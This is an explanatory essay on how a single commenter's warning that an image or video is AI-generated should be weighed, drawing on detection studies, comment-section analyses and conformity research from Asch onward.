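# When One Person Warns That Content Is AI-Generated: How the Warning Spreads or Fails

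## What a lone warning is and how much it should change a reader's mind

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that artificial intelligence made or substantially altered. They often appear unlabeled on social platforms among ordinary photographs and footage, and sometimes a commenter is the first to say publicly that an item is synthetic. How much that comment should change other users' minds depends on how reliable such comments are.

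In a well-documented case that seems to date from 2024, a Facebook account called "Little babies" posted an AI-generated picture of four elderly women, with a caption saying that they were quadruplets who had turned 90 that day and were waiting for congratulations. The picture drew more than 180,000 reactions and nearly 72,000 comments, according to The Daily Dot's *‘Happy Birthday QUEENS’*. Many commenters sent the sisters good wishes, but a handful recognized that the picture was fake. "It's AI y'all," one user wrote. "Quit with the birthday wishes." Others pointed to the overlong arms and odd fingers. Facebook had not put a notice on the picture when the article appeared.

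That comment is a lone warning, meaning one person's public statement that an item is AI-generated, made while the visible crowd treats it as real. It counts as lone even if a few others are writing the same thing further down the thread, because it appears as a single dissenting comment in a long run of congratulations.

The item may be a real one that AI has altered. In 2025 a police department in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add the department's insignia to a genuine photograph of seized drugs, and ChatGPT altered the whole picture. Followers noticed garbled text and an unnatural sheen. The department first denied that the image was AI-generated, then apologised, as PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025) reports. The term "deepfake" is narrower and refers to synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not.

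A reader who comes across a warning usually has some view of the item already. The reader's private impression is the judgment they would make from the item alone. On Facebook, the reaction count appears right under the picture, so few people form a private impression before seeing how others reacted.

### Weighing a warning

Two rates measure how accurately a person flags synthetic content. The hit rate is the share of synthetic items they flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items they flag. Neither rate is useful alone, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by calling everything fake.

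Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, combines the two. It is simplest in odds. A 20% chance that an item is fake means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule then reads:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 20% of items are fake, and the warner has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, so a warning raises the odds of a fake from 0.25 to 0.875, which is a probability of about 47%. Counting gives the same answer: among 1,000 items, 200 of them fake, the warner flags 140 fakes and 160 real items, so 140 of the 300 warnings are correct.

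Now keep the hit rate at 70% and raise the false-alarm rate to 60%. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.17 and the reader should move only from 20% to about 23%. Both people catch exactly as many fakes. The second also flags 480 real items, and their warnings are nearly worthless because of it. (Repeated false alarms may also wear down trust in genuine footage, a separate cost.)

Even after a warning from the better warner, the chance that the item is fake is just under 50%. With these numbers, staying undecided is correct, even if it can look stubborn, because a reader who immediately concluded "fake" would be wrong slightly more often than right. The chance also depends on how common fakes are. If only 5% of comparable items are fake, the same warning raises it to about 16%.

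Multiplying odds gets clumsy once several people have spoken. It is easier to use the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale. With natural logarithms, a 20% belief has log-odds of −1.39. The good warning adds 1.25 and brings the total to −0.13, which is the 47% from before. A second warning of the same quality adds another 1.25 and raises the reader's belief to about 75%.

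If someone with the same rates examines the item and judges it real, that judgment also has a weight, −0.98, so two such judgments outweigh one warning. Most of the quadruplets' well-wishers plainly hadn't studied the picture and reached separate verdicts. If they had, their comments would far outweigh any dissenter's. Some may also have been going along with the comments above theirs. In an information cascade, people follow earlier judgments whatever their own impression, so the later judgments add no evidence.

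The same condition applies to warnings. Ten users repeating one user's remark count as one warning. A warning about shiny skin adds less than its likelihood ratio suggests if the reader had already noticed the skin and allowed for it. A warning that gives a reason can add more, because readers can check it. If a commenter writes "Look at the arms," readers can go back to the picture and judge the arms for themselves, without relying on the commenter's track record.

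### How well people tell synthetic from real

Readers almost never know a stranger's hit rate or false-alarm rate, so the best available substitute is how well people in general perform. In 2021, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people could not reliably detect deepfakes, and that neither awareness nor financial incentives helped (recounted in Kim and Kim, 2026, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*). That finding is dated, because both the generators and the public's familiarity with them have changed since.

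Kim and Kim's own results are much more encouraging. They had 1,664 adults judge 20 portraits each, a mix of real photographs and images made by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3, and average accuracy was 85.2%. A follow-up with almost the same sample, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found that participants flagged 84.7% of the AI portraits and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the real ones. Accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties.

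Portraits like these may be among the easiest images to judge. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, used the same public collection of real faces and also had ChatGPT produce the synthetic counterparts, yet their 110 participants were right only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The study's average scores imply that people flagged roughly 22% of the synthetic faces and 40% of the real ones as fake, so a typical person's judgment that one of those faces was fake was evidence that it was real. It is not clear why the two results differ so much. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, brightness and blur of each synthetic picture to match its real twin. Kim and Kim gave participants four practice trials with feedback, and the image generators also differed.

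Other results on still images are closer to Kramer's. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found 54% accuracy among 165 users shown deliberately difficult pictures. Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, describes an experiment by James Dunn and colleagues that compared 36 "super-recognisers", people with exceptional memory for faces, with 89 motivated controls. The super-recognisers scored 57.3% and the controls 50.7%. Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers raised accuracy, but pooling the controls' answers did not, as expected when each person's judgment has a log-odds weight of about zero.

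Video matters more for news, and people detect fake video moderately well. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 adults aged 21 to 40 short clips of public figures, with sound. Participants caught 282 of 390 deepfakes and wrongly flagged 82 of 390 real clips, rates close to those of the good warner in the worked example. Most drew on the voices and on what they knew about the speaker.

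Silent footage of unknown people and places gives a viewer less to go on. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 US adults watched everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They flagged 61.5% of the AI videos and 36.5% of the real ones. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people recognised 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had produced from a text description. They also wrongly flagged 36% of real clips, and about half of the real nature footage.

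A correct warning would matter most for crisis footage. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, took opening frames from real videos of wars, disasters and emergencies and had nine generators continue them. Their 20 reviewers flagged 60.3% of the generated clips and 22.8% of the real ones as AI-generated. They flagged 40.7% of the clips from one generator, Seedance 2.0. In 633 cases, all five reviewers assigned to a generated clip judged it real, so a comment thread among them would have contained no warning.

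The table converts these rates into likelihood ratios. It also shows how much one warning from an average participant should change a reader's estimate of the probability that the content is AI-generated, starting from 20%.

| Material | Synthetic items flagged | Real items flagged | Likelihood ratio | Belief after one warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits (Kim and colleagues) | 84.7% | 14.3% | 5.9 | 60% |
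| Deepfakes of public figures (Chen and Goh) | 72% | 21% | 3.4 | 46% |
| Crisis footage (Liang and colleagues) | 60.3% | 22.8% | 2.6 | 40% |
| Everyday scenes (Xue and colleagues) | 61.5% | 36.5% | 1.7 | 30% |
| Text-to-video clips (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 43% | 36% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Matched ChatGPT faces (Kramer and colleagues) | about 22% | about 40% | about 0.6 | about 12% |

A single figure for "human accuracy" would not help a reader much, because the same commenter's warning can deserve serious attention under a clip of a politician and almost none under a clip of a glacier.

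The same calculation applies to AI models, which Kim and colleagues also tested on the portraits. Claude Fable 5, released in July 2026, flagged every synthetic portrait but also 22.7% of the real ones, so its likelihood ratio was 4.4, below the human average. GPT-5.6 Sol missed about one synthetic portrait in eight but wrongly flagged only about one real photograph in 66. Its ratio was about 57, although one more false alarm would have halved it. A user's warning is therefore weaker evidence if it relies on Claude Fable 5's verdict than if it relies on GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though Claude Fable 5 caught every synthetic portrait.

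### Does confidence help?

All these experiments required people to judge every item, whereas Facebook users can choose when to speak up. Someone who does so only when certain might flag just 20% of fakes and 2% of real items, for a likelihood ratio of 10, which is higher than any human result in the table. Volunteered warnings could therefore be much more informative than the laboratory judgments, but only if people tend to be certain when they are right, and the evidence on that is mixed.

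In Xue and colleagues' study, the weakest quarter of participants expected to get 59% of the videos right and got 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and got 82%. These errors cancelled out, so the average expected and actual scores were both 62%. When participants rated their certainty video by video, the weakest quarter averaged 62% and the strongest 67%. Two commenters who sound equally sure could therefore be from opposite ends of the range. People who reported more AI literacy did perform better, but they also overrated themselves.

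Chen and Goh found that participants felt equally sure about real and fake clips, although they were less accurate on the fakes. In Dunn's experiment, confidence had some relation to accuracy among super-recognisers but none among ordinary viewers. Kim and Kim's results for portraits were again more encouraging, with a moderate correlation between self-rated detection ability and accuracy (0.41 for people on phones, 0.27 on computers). But participants rated their ability in general, after the task, so the correlation does not show that people know *which* of their judgments to trust. Confidence seems to be a weak sign of accuracy, probably stronger where the task is easier.

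Overconfidence affects readers too. Xue and colleagues' participants placed themselves, on average, 12.8 percentile points above their true rank. A reader who wrongly believes they are better than most at spotting AI-generated content will tend to give a stranger's warning too little weight.

### The stages a warning passes through

When someone correctly recognizes that an item is synthetic, several more things have to happen before this changes anything for other people. That person has to say so in front of a crowd that disagrees. Readers have to believe the warning at least as much as the likelihood ratio supports. People who judge the item later, such as commenters and reporters, have to start from the warning rather than from the crowd's opinion. Finally, the platform has to display the warning where people who never open the comments will see it.

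Someone noticed that the quadruplets were AI-generated and said so in a comment, but how many readers it persuaded is unknown, and Facebook displayed no warning of its own. In late 2025, a group of AI-generated videos showed supposed recipients of US food stamps. Under one of them, a fake television interview on TikTok, nearly two-thirds of more than 3,000 commenters responded as if it were real, according to a New York Times analysis reprinted in The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). Fox News also treated such footage as authentic, but warnings about these videos had more visible effect than the quadruplets comment. Fox corrected its coverage after online commenters pointed out that the videos were AI-generated, according to KFF, a US health policy organisation. By then the videos had been spreading for some time. Platforms' own labels are often no quicker,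 and The Star describes some that appeared only after thousands or even millions of people had watched.

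## Who notices synthetic media and who says so in public

A comment thread may contain no warning because nobody realized that the item was synthetic, or because the people who did realize kept quiet. It may also contain a warning that hardly anyone reads because it is buried under other comments. In each case, someone scrolling past sees a crowd that seems to believe the item. These causes need different remedies, since training people to spot fakes does not help a viewer who has already spotted one but is afraid to say so.

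### When nobody notices

Researchers measure detection rates in the laboratory by asking people to look for fakes, but users scrolling through a feed get no such instruction. Xue and colleagues point out that clips of cats playing or people cooking resemble everyday footage and may never make viewers wonder whether they are fake. Participants in their study had to classify every clip, so they probably caught more fakes than casual viewers would.

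According to *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), viewers' gaze did not differ significantly between AI-generated and real videos, but changed when they were trying to detect fakes. Flaws in a synthetic clip apparently don't attract attention by themselves, but people look for them once they are suspicious.

Some items fool nearly everyone who does look. In Liang and colleagues' test on crisis footage, reviewers judged generated clips real 33.9% of the time. If those mistakes had fallen at random, all three reviewers would have been wrong about roughly 4% of the clips, but they were all wrong about 1,080 of 16,038, or 6.7%. Two more reviewers then looked at those 1,080 clips, and both judged 633 of them (59%) real, where random mistakes would have given about 11%. About half of those 633 clips came from two of the nine generators, Kling and Seedance 2.0. A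 larger audience is therefore less protection than it seems, since a clip that fools three people will probably fool the next two.

Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where everyone expects to be asked whether images, videos and audio are real. Anyone who calls an item AI-generated must give a reason, and a bot sums up the members' opinion after 12 hours. Some posters already know the answer and are testing the others. On 285 such posts, the community was right 72.3% of the time. It caught 95 of 119 AI-generated items and wrongly flagged 55 of 166 real ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. False alarms outnumbered misses by more than two to one, so this forum has no shortage of warnings. But its members have chosen to spend time looking for fakes, and finding one there doesn't spoil other people's enjoyment.

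### What ordinary comment sections contain

Ordinary threads contain far fewer objections. In *Cognitive psychologist explains why AI images fool so many people*, the psychologist Robbins (2025) describes AI-generated pictures of tiny homes with staircases to nowhere and sinks within sinks. Commenters admired the style and rarely mentioned the errors.

Counts from Facebook support that impression. For *The illusion of reality*, Miskolczi collected 146 images from 12 public pages between March and May 2025, mostly sentimental scenes such as elderly couples' anniversaries and forgotten birthdays. He kept only images that had at least two types of visual error and that an online detector rated at least 60% likely to be AI-generated. After he removed apparent bots and meaningless entries, 8,922 comments remained, which he sorted partly by keyword. Of these, 1,980 were birthday wishes, 1,490 were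 religious messages, and only 269 (3%) called the image AI-generated or fake. Another 151 insulted the people who believed it, and 16 made ironic jokes. The average image had about 61 comments, fewer than two of which were explicit warnings. These counts are rough because the search terms for warnings included common words such as "made" and "attention".

Miskolczi argues that the supportive comments made the pictures more believable. Some users referred to the other commenters, including one who wrote, "Everyone is right—this is truly amazing work." He told Dolan (2026), in *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook*, that comment sections are "credibility engines" that can "lock in" the belief that an image is real. That is plausible, but he inferred it from the wording of comments and did not compare reactions to the same picture with and without the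 praise. He also told Dolan that many people commented to feel less alone or to get a reply, and they could have done so without thinking much about whether the picture was real.

Some of that crowd may have been bots. Miskolczi attributed about a fifth of the comments he first collected to bots, using a method that nobody has validated. If the method is roughly right, a person thinking of objecting would have overestimated how many people disagreed.

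Recognition was much more common under a set of crude TikTok deepfakes. Texty's *How easy it is to manipulate us* classified more than 10,000 comments on four videos, apparently in 2024, from a comic channel that put Ukrainian politicians' faces on soldiers at the front. The faces hardly blinked and sometimes slipped, yet only 23% of commenters clearly recognized the fake, and at least 20% sincerely thanked or praised the politicians. Texty could not classify another 41%. Those who recognized the fake often laughed at everyone else or thanked the channel for the joke, which is not quite a warning.

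Another 12% were suspicious but reached the wrong conclusion. They objected that there was no sand in Bakhmut or that the soldier's hands were too clean, and some accused the politician of staging the scene. Their public comments would have left a reader believing that the politician was really in the video.

Disbelief can also come from political loyalty, without anyone detecting a fake. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) examined reactions on X to two recordings that circulated during Sudan's civil war. Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted one of them in March 2024, an audio clip in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that it was AI-generated. Mohamed coded 106 of the most-liked comments and found that 82.1% expressed distrust, but the most common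 complaint was about Gould and his motives, and other users disputed his caption or defended the army.

Mohamed reports that 10.3% of comments raised AI use, but this is probably a share of labels, since each distrustful comment could carry up to three and the percentages add up to about 100. The published figures fit a total of 146 labels, 15 of them for AI use. If that is right, about 14% of the 106 comments called the recording fabricated. Around 24 others rejected Gould's story but accepted the recording, or at least did not dispute it. One defended the army's use of the buildings that al-Burhan supposedly mentioned. Including the ten comments that trusted the post, about a third of the sample did not challenge the fabricated audio.

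The other recording was genuine. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him talking with two others was AI-generated. Of 105 comments on his statement, 91.4% rejected his claim and 1.9% accepted it. By the same calculation as before, about 45 comments argued against the AI explanation, three times as many as raised AI under Gould's post. One pointed to a moment where two voices overlapped, which its writer thought AI could not yet imitate. Much of the difference may be because Ardol, unlike Gould, brought up AI himself, although his bad reputation gave people another reason to disbelieve him.

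The largest collection is in Hou's *Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model*, which uses 11,942 comments gathered from Chinese platforms in July 2024. The comments responded to rumours such as the collapse of the Hanging Monastery, a cliffside temple. Two coders classed 9.5% of them as analytical and 90.5% as emotional or based on mental shortcuts. The 9.5% doesn't measure the share of people who saw through the rumours, because the larger group also included people who evidently knew the content was fake, such as those who wrote "AI is scary these days" or demanded punishment for the rumour-mongers.

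In Hou's coding, only 571 comments, or 4.8%, offered evidence or logic for or against a rumour. In one, the commenter pointed out that a video of a supposed battle between people and monkeys on Mount Emei showed long-tailed African monkeys, whereas the mountain's macaques have short tails.

### Doubters who say nothing

None of these counts includes people who had doubts but did not comment. Miskolczi's 3% means that about 3% of viewers doubted the pictures if doubters and believers comment equally often, but about 24% if doubters are a tenth as likely as believers to comment. Comment data cannot distinguish between these cases. Setionago (2026) also notes in *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* that Miskolczi's study cannot establish how many users believed the images and how many were being ironic. To find the silent doubters, researchers would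 have to ask viewers for their private impressions before showing them the comments.

There is little research on why people hold back, as *Online Silence* observes, and much of it concerns health misinformation. One deterrent is expected hostility. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) summarises research in which people who publicly challenged false content were often personally attacked, which discouraged them from doing it again. *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (2024) also lists harassment and bullying among the risks.

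People may also keep quiet to avoid awkwardness. Andrew Chadwick, Cristian Vaccari and Natalie-Anne Hall of Loughborough University studied vaccine misinformation on private messaging apps. Nieman Lab's *Conflict avoidance keeps people from calling out misinformation in messaging groups* (2022) describes one parent who doubted a claim in a school WhatsApp group and asked a friend about it separately, but was "too cowardly to call it out in front of 30 other school parents". Such silence can make a false claim look more legitimate, according to *Why people don't call out COVID-19 vaccine falsehoods on WhatsApp* (2022).

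Many respondents in *How the General Public Navigates Health Misinformation on Social Media* also ignored false claims to avoid conflict or because they thought correcting them was futile. Some acted when the claims affected people they loved, a motive viewers don't have when they see a post about an AI-generated stranger's birthday.

Younger adults may be better at noticing synthetic media but slightly less inclined to speak up about it. In Kim and Kim's portrait experiment, they were much better detectors than older adults. In *Dynamics of social corrections to peers sharing COVID-19 misinformation on WhatsApp*, a Brazilian survey, participants aged 18 to 54 scored higher on passivity than older participants (2.33 against 2.12). The Brazilian difference is small, though, and correcting an acquaintance about COVID-19 differs from telling strangers that a picture is fake.

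In 1974, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a more general explanation, the "spiral of silence". In her theory, people keep track of which opinions are popular, and those who think they are in the minority stay quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the minority look smaller than it is, which discourages others who agree with them. If she is right, every birthday wish under the quadruplets' picture made the next objection harder to write. Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people sometimes joined a unanimous group in giving an obviously wrong answer, make this plausible. But people may not mind being isolated among strangers on Facebook very much, and none of the comment-section studies measured fear of isolation.

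Doubters may instead assume that someone else will speak. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this in 1985 as the "volunteer's dilemma". Suppose *n* people have noticed a fake. Each gains *b* if a warning appears, whoever writes it, and writing one costs *c*. If each person stays silent with probability *q*, speaking yields *b* − *c*, while silence yields *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), because a warning appears unless all the others are silent too. People are willing to do either only when the two are equal, which requires:

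*q*^(*n*−1) = *c* ÷ *b*

If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, each of two people speaks with a probability of 80%, and the chance that neither does is 4%. With ten people, each speaks with a probability of about 16%, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 17%. In this model, a warning becomes less likely as more people notice. Real users can check whether someone has already posted a warning, which should help in a short thread but not in one with 72,000 comments.

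Ordinary users nevertheless write most of the corrections that appear. *Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) cites a study of COVID-19 misinformation on Twitter in which ordinary users wrote 96% of corrections. Most users may still say nothing, since a tiny fraction of a large audience can write many comments.

More doubters might speak up if they thought others expected them to. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* reports that messages that recommended reporting misleading posts and said how many people did so led users to flag more fake news. In *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, messages that said only what other people do, without saying what they approve of, had no significant effect. Flagging is usually private, though, so a message that gets people to flag a post may not get them to object publicly.

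### Warnings that other comments bury

Other users may not see a warning once it is posted. If 3% of a thread's comments are warnings, a reader who looks at ten chosen at random has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one. But platforms do not order comments at random. Where they favour comments that attract likes, an audience that believes the content is real will push congratulations up and warnings down, and a sceptical audience will do the reverse.

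The available studies provide little evidence of how often this happens. Miskolczi did not report where the 269 comments about AI appeared, so they could have been at the top of their threads or where almost nobody saw them. Mohamed sampled the most-liked comments, so the 15 or so calling Gould's audio fabricated had some support, but most of the visible commenters there already distrusted the post. Page owners can also hide or delete comments on Facebook, and a page that earns money from engagement has a reason to remove warnings. Researchers who collect the comments later cannot tell whether any warnings were deleted.

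On X, a note written by other users may appear on the post itself after a delay. Until then, readers depend on the comments, including readers who are still deciding whether to voice a doubt. A doubter who sees only congratulations can't tell that anyone agrees, even if fifty people have written the same objection further down.

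## Why one dissenting voice weakens pressure to conform

Someone who suspects that a picture is synthetic has an ally if even one comment among the congratulations says so. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch measured how much one such ally reduces conformity, using a task far easier than spotting a fake.

### Asch's line experiments

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, had seven to nine male students in a classroom match a line on one card to one of three lines on another and call out their answers in turn. All but one of them were working for him, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line. The remaining student, who didn't know this, answered near the end. The correct answer was easy to see, as people who judged the lines alone were right more than 99% of the time, according to Asch (1956) in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*.

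Against a unanimous majority, the 123 subjects gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did, while some went along with the majority in nearly every round. Asch had told the accomplices not to look directly at the subject or act surprised at his answers, so they applied no open pressure.

Beyond three people, the size of the majority hardly mattered. Subjects gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. With four to 15 opponents, the rate stayed between 31% and 37%. If the same holds online, thousands of birthday wishes create little more social pressure than the first few.

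One ally made much more difference than a dozen extra opponents. When Asch gave the subject a partner who answered correctly, errors fell to roughly 9%, a quarter of their previous rate. Subjects felt warmly towards the partner but denied that he was the reason for their independence. Some of the group's influence remained, because people judging alone made errors less than 1% of the time. Alvaro and Crano (2017) therefore overstate the effect when they write, in *Reflections on Gabriel Mugny's Contributions to Attitude-Centric Theory and Research*, that a single defector removed all of the group's influence.

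### Broken unanimity and correct information

A truthful partner breaks the group's unanimity and also confirms the right answer. To find out which of these mattered, Asch introduced dissenters who also gave wrong answers. In one version, the majority chose a moderately wrong line and the dissenter chose an even worse one. Subjects' errors dropped to 9%, about the same as with a truthful partner, even though the dissenter's answer did not help them identify the right line.

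In another version, the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose one closer to the right length. The dissent reduced the majority's effect by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate. Subjects unwilling to give the right answer apparently gave the dissenter's instead. Asch gives no sample sizes for these two versions, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

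Comments on synthetic media can offer the same kind of compromise. When TikTok users accused a deepfaked Ukrainian politician of staging the scene, they showed other doubters that not everyone was convinced, but also gave them another wrong explanation to accept.

A dissenter can reduce conformity without seeming competent. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Conformity* describes an experiment by Vernon Allen and John Levine in which conformity fell even though the dissenter wore thick glasses and complained that he could not see the lines very well. A commenter who calls everything fake might therefore embolden doubters as effectively as a careful one, even though the commenter's warnings are about as likely to appear on real footage as on fake footage. Such a commenter would also embolden people who wrongly doubt real footage.

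Asch also tested what happens when support disappears. For six rounds a partner answered correctly, and 18 of 27 subjects never yielded to the majority. The partner then joined the majority, and subjects yielded about as often as people who had never had an ally. In another version the partner left the room, supposedly for an appointment, and errors rose less sharply. By analogy, a commenter who retracts a correct warning after being mocked may discourage other doubters more than one who posts it and never returns.

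### How well the result has held up

Franzen and Mader recruited 210 people at the University of Bern for a replication, published in 2023 as *The power of social influence*, and analysed data from 202. Each subject sat with five accomplices, who gave wrong answers in six of ten rounds. Subjects followed the wrong answers 33% of the time, or 25% when each correct answer earned one Swiss franc.

The same subjects then answered five political questions. When the accomplices said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the accomplices said the opposite. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader call a conformity rate of 38% and compare with the result for the line task. But the gap adds the shift towards "yes" in one group to the shift towards "no" in the other, so if the two were equal, each would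 be about 19 points.

FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an online atlas of replications, lists this study and one from Bosnia and Herzegovina as successful replications. In the latter, participants followed the majority 35.4% of the time. Franzen and Mader also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%.

The failures to find conformity come from small samples. In one Japanese experiment, participants wore special glasses that showed them different lines on the same screen, so no accomplices were needed. The 16 women conformed but the 10 men did not. In another experiment, conformity disappeared when individuals earned money for correct answers, but only ten people were in that condition and some may have noticed the trick. The basic effect therefore looks secure, at least among students judging lines in front of strangers.

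### Wanting to be right and wanting to fit in

Asch's subjects gave different reasons for yielding. Some quickly concluded, "I am wrong, they are right." Others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Many suspected that the majority were "sheep" following whoever had spoken first, but went along anyway.

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard named the two main motives for conforming. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads them to conform to others' expectations, for example to avoid ridicule, so they may say something they don't believe.

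To separate normative from informational influence, Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line task with students at New York University. Some sat face to face with three accomplices. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and watched lights that supposedly showed the other participants' choices. Over 24 rounds in which the others were wrong, subjects made an average of 7.08 errors face to face and 5.92 behind the partitions. Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors. Many participants had not realized that their answers were anonymous, so normative influence may account for a larger share. Still, much of the influence was probably informational, and a Facebook user with a pseudonym would not escape it.

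Writing down an answer before seeing anyone else's had a much bigger effect. It cut errors to 1.67 face to face and 1.37 behind the partitions, even though the experimenters said they would not collect the sheets. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that participants still felt publicly committed, because an erasable pad that only the participant would see worked less well. The result suggests that viewers who settled on a private impression before seeing any reactions would be harder to sway, although Facebook's layout gives them little chance to do so.

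How people respond to a crowd also depends on how hard the task is and how much they care about the answer. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, had participants identify people they had seen, alongside accomplices who gave wrong answers. Some participants could win $20 for accuracy. On easy versions of the task, the prize roughly halved conformity, to an error rate of 15%. On hard versions, it increased conformity. This makes sense if people who badly want to be right rely on others mainly when they can't see the answer themselves.

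Franzen and Mader caution that the experiment had only 90 participants, but Baron and colleagues found the same increase on hard tasks in a second study. Similarly, in online experiments, 391 people answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer, and paying them for accuracy made them choose that answer more often. Urging people to take accuracy seriously might therefore help them reject a crude fake but make them more likely to follow the crowd when the fake is good. This can happen even when people don't fear disapproval, and information cascades can also occur without social pressure.

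### Can a minority change what others see?

Asch's partner helped people who already disagreed with the majority. In 1969, the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues tested whether a minority could also influence people who had no doubts. They showed blue slides to groups of six that included two accomplices, who called every slide green. The other four people said "green" 8.42% of the time, compared with 0.25% in a control group, according to Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016) in *Minority Influence*. When the accomplices said "green" in only two-thirds of the rounds, the figure was 1.25%. So the minority had to be consistent, and even then it had less than a quarter of the effect of Asch's majorities.

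After the group session, participants classified blue-green discs on their own. Those who had heard the consistent minority were more inclined to call the discs green. But Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) conceded in *Studies in Social Influence* that these participants might simply have picked up the word "green".

Moscovici and Personnaz tried to rule this out with afterimages, the complementary colours that people see on a white screen after looking at a coloured slide. Blue leaves a yellow-orange afterimage and green a reddish-purple one. They told each of 36 women either that most earlier participants had seen the slides as green or that only 18.2% had, and then had an accomplice call the blue slides green. Women who believed the accomplice was in the minority reported afterimages closer to reddish-purple. The other women's reports didn't shift, and neither did those of ten more women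 in a control group. Moscovici and Personnaz concluded that a minority could change perception itself. In their theory, people who disagree with a majority wonder what is wrong with themselves, but those who disagree with a persistent minority eventually look again at the object.

Later studies have cast doubt on the afterimage result. One replication found the shift with majorities as well as minorities, and another found it only in participants who were suspicious of the experiment. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* (Martin, 1998) reports five experiments and attributes the shifts to suspicion and to a gradual drift in afterimages over repeated trials. The original study is therefore poor evidence that a dissenter can change what people literally see.

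Wendy Wood and colleagues' 1994 meta-analysis of 97 experiments on minority influence found that minorities had more effect on private and indirect measures than on what people said publicly, as Butera and colleagues report. Indirect measures cover related issues that the minority did not mention. For instance, a message in favour of abortion changed Spanish schoolgirls' views on contraception but not, on the whole, on abortion. The meta-analysis did not support Moscovici's claim that majorities change only public behaviour. Alvaro and Crano add that a minority's effect on the targeted opinion often appeared only after a delay.

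If warnings work in the same way, the replies beneath them will understate their influence. A reader might ignore "It's AI y'all" and add a birthday wish, but be slightly more suspicious of the next picture. However, most of the later experiments concerned political or social attitudes, which can change by degrees, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to a factual question about one image.

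Dissent may also get people to look harder. In an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and Joel Wachtler, described by Butera and colleagues, participants searched for a standard figure hidden inside more complicated ones. Two accomplices in a group of six pointed to a difficult figure, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Either way, the other participants found more correct answers that nobody had mentioned than participants did when four accomplices formed a majority. A commenter who wrongly criticises the hands in a synthetic picture might likewise prompt someone else to notice the garbled lettering.

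### When viewers cannot see the answer

Asch's subjects nearly all knew the right answer, so an ally only had to make it easier to say. Many viewers of a convincing fake don't recognise it as one, so they have no right answer to withhold. The table shows how much this difference could matter, using the detection rates from the first section. It assumes that viewers who privately recognise a fake yield to the crowd as often as Asch's subjects did, 36.8% of the time without an ally and a quarter as often with one.

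| Material | Right when judging alone, per 100 people | Say so against a unanimous crowd | Say so with one ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asch's lines | over 99 | 63 | 91 |
| AI portraits | 85 | 54 | 77 |
| AI-generated crisis footage | 60 | 38 | 55 |
| Matched ChatGPT faces | 22 | 14 | 20 |

With Asch's lines, one ally adds 28 correct public answers per 100 people. With the matched faces, an ally adds only six, and 78 of the 100 people still believe that the face is real. These figures are not forecasts. Asch's subjects had to answer aloud, while a Facebook user can scroll on, so online pressure may mainly keep people silent. People who are unsure of their own judgment probably yield more readily than Asch's subjects did, but people among strangers online may care less about standing out. In any case, an ally's effect is limited, because an ally can only free people to speak if they have noticed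 something.

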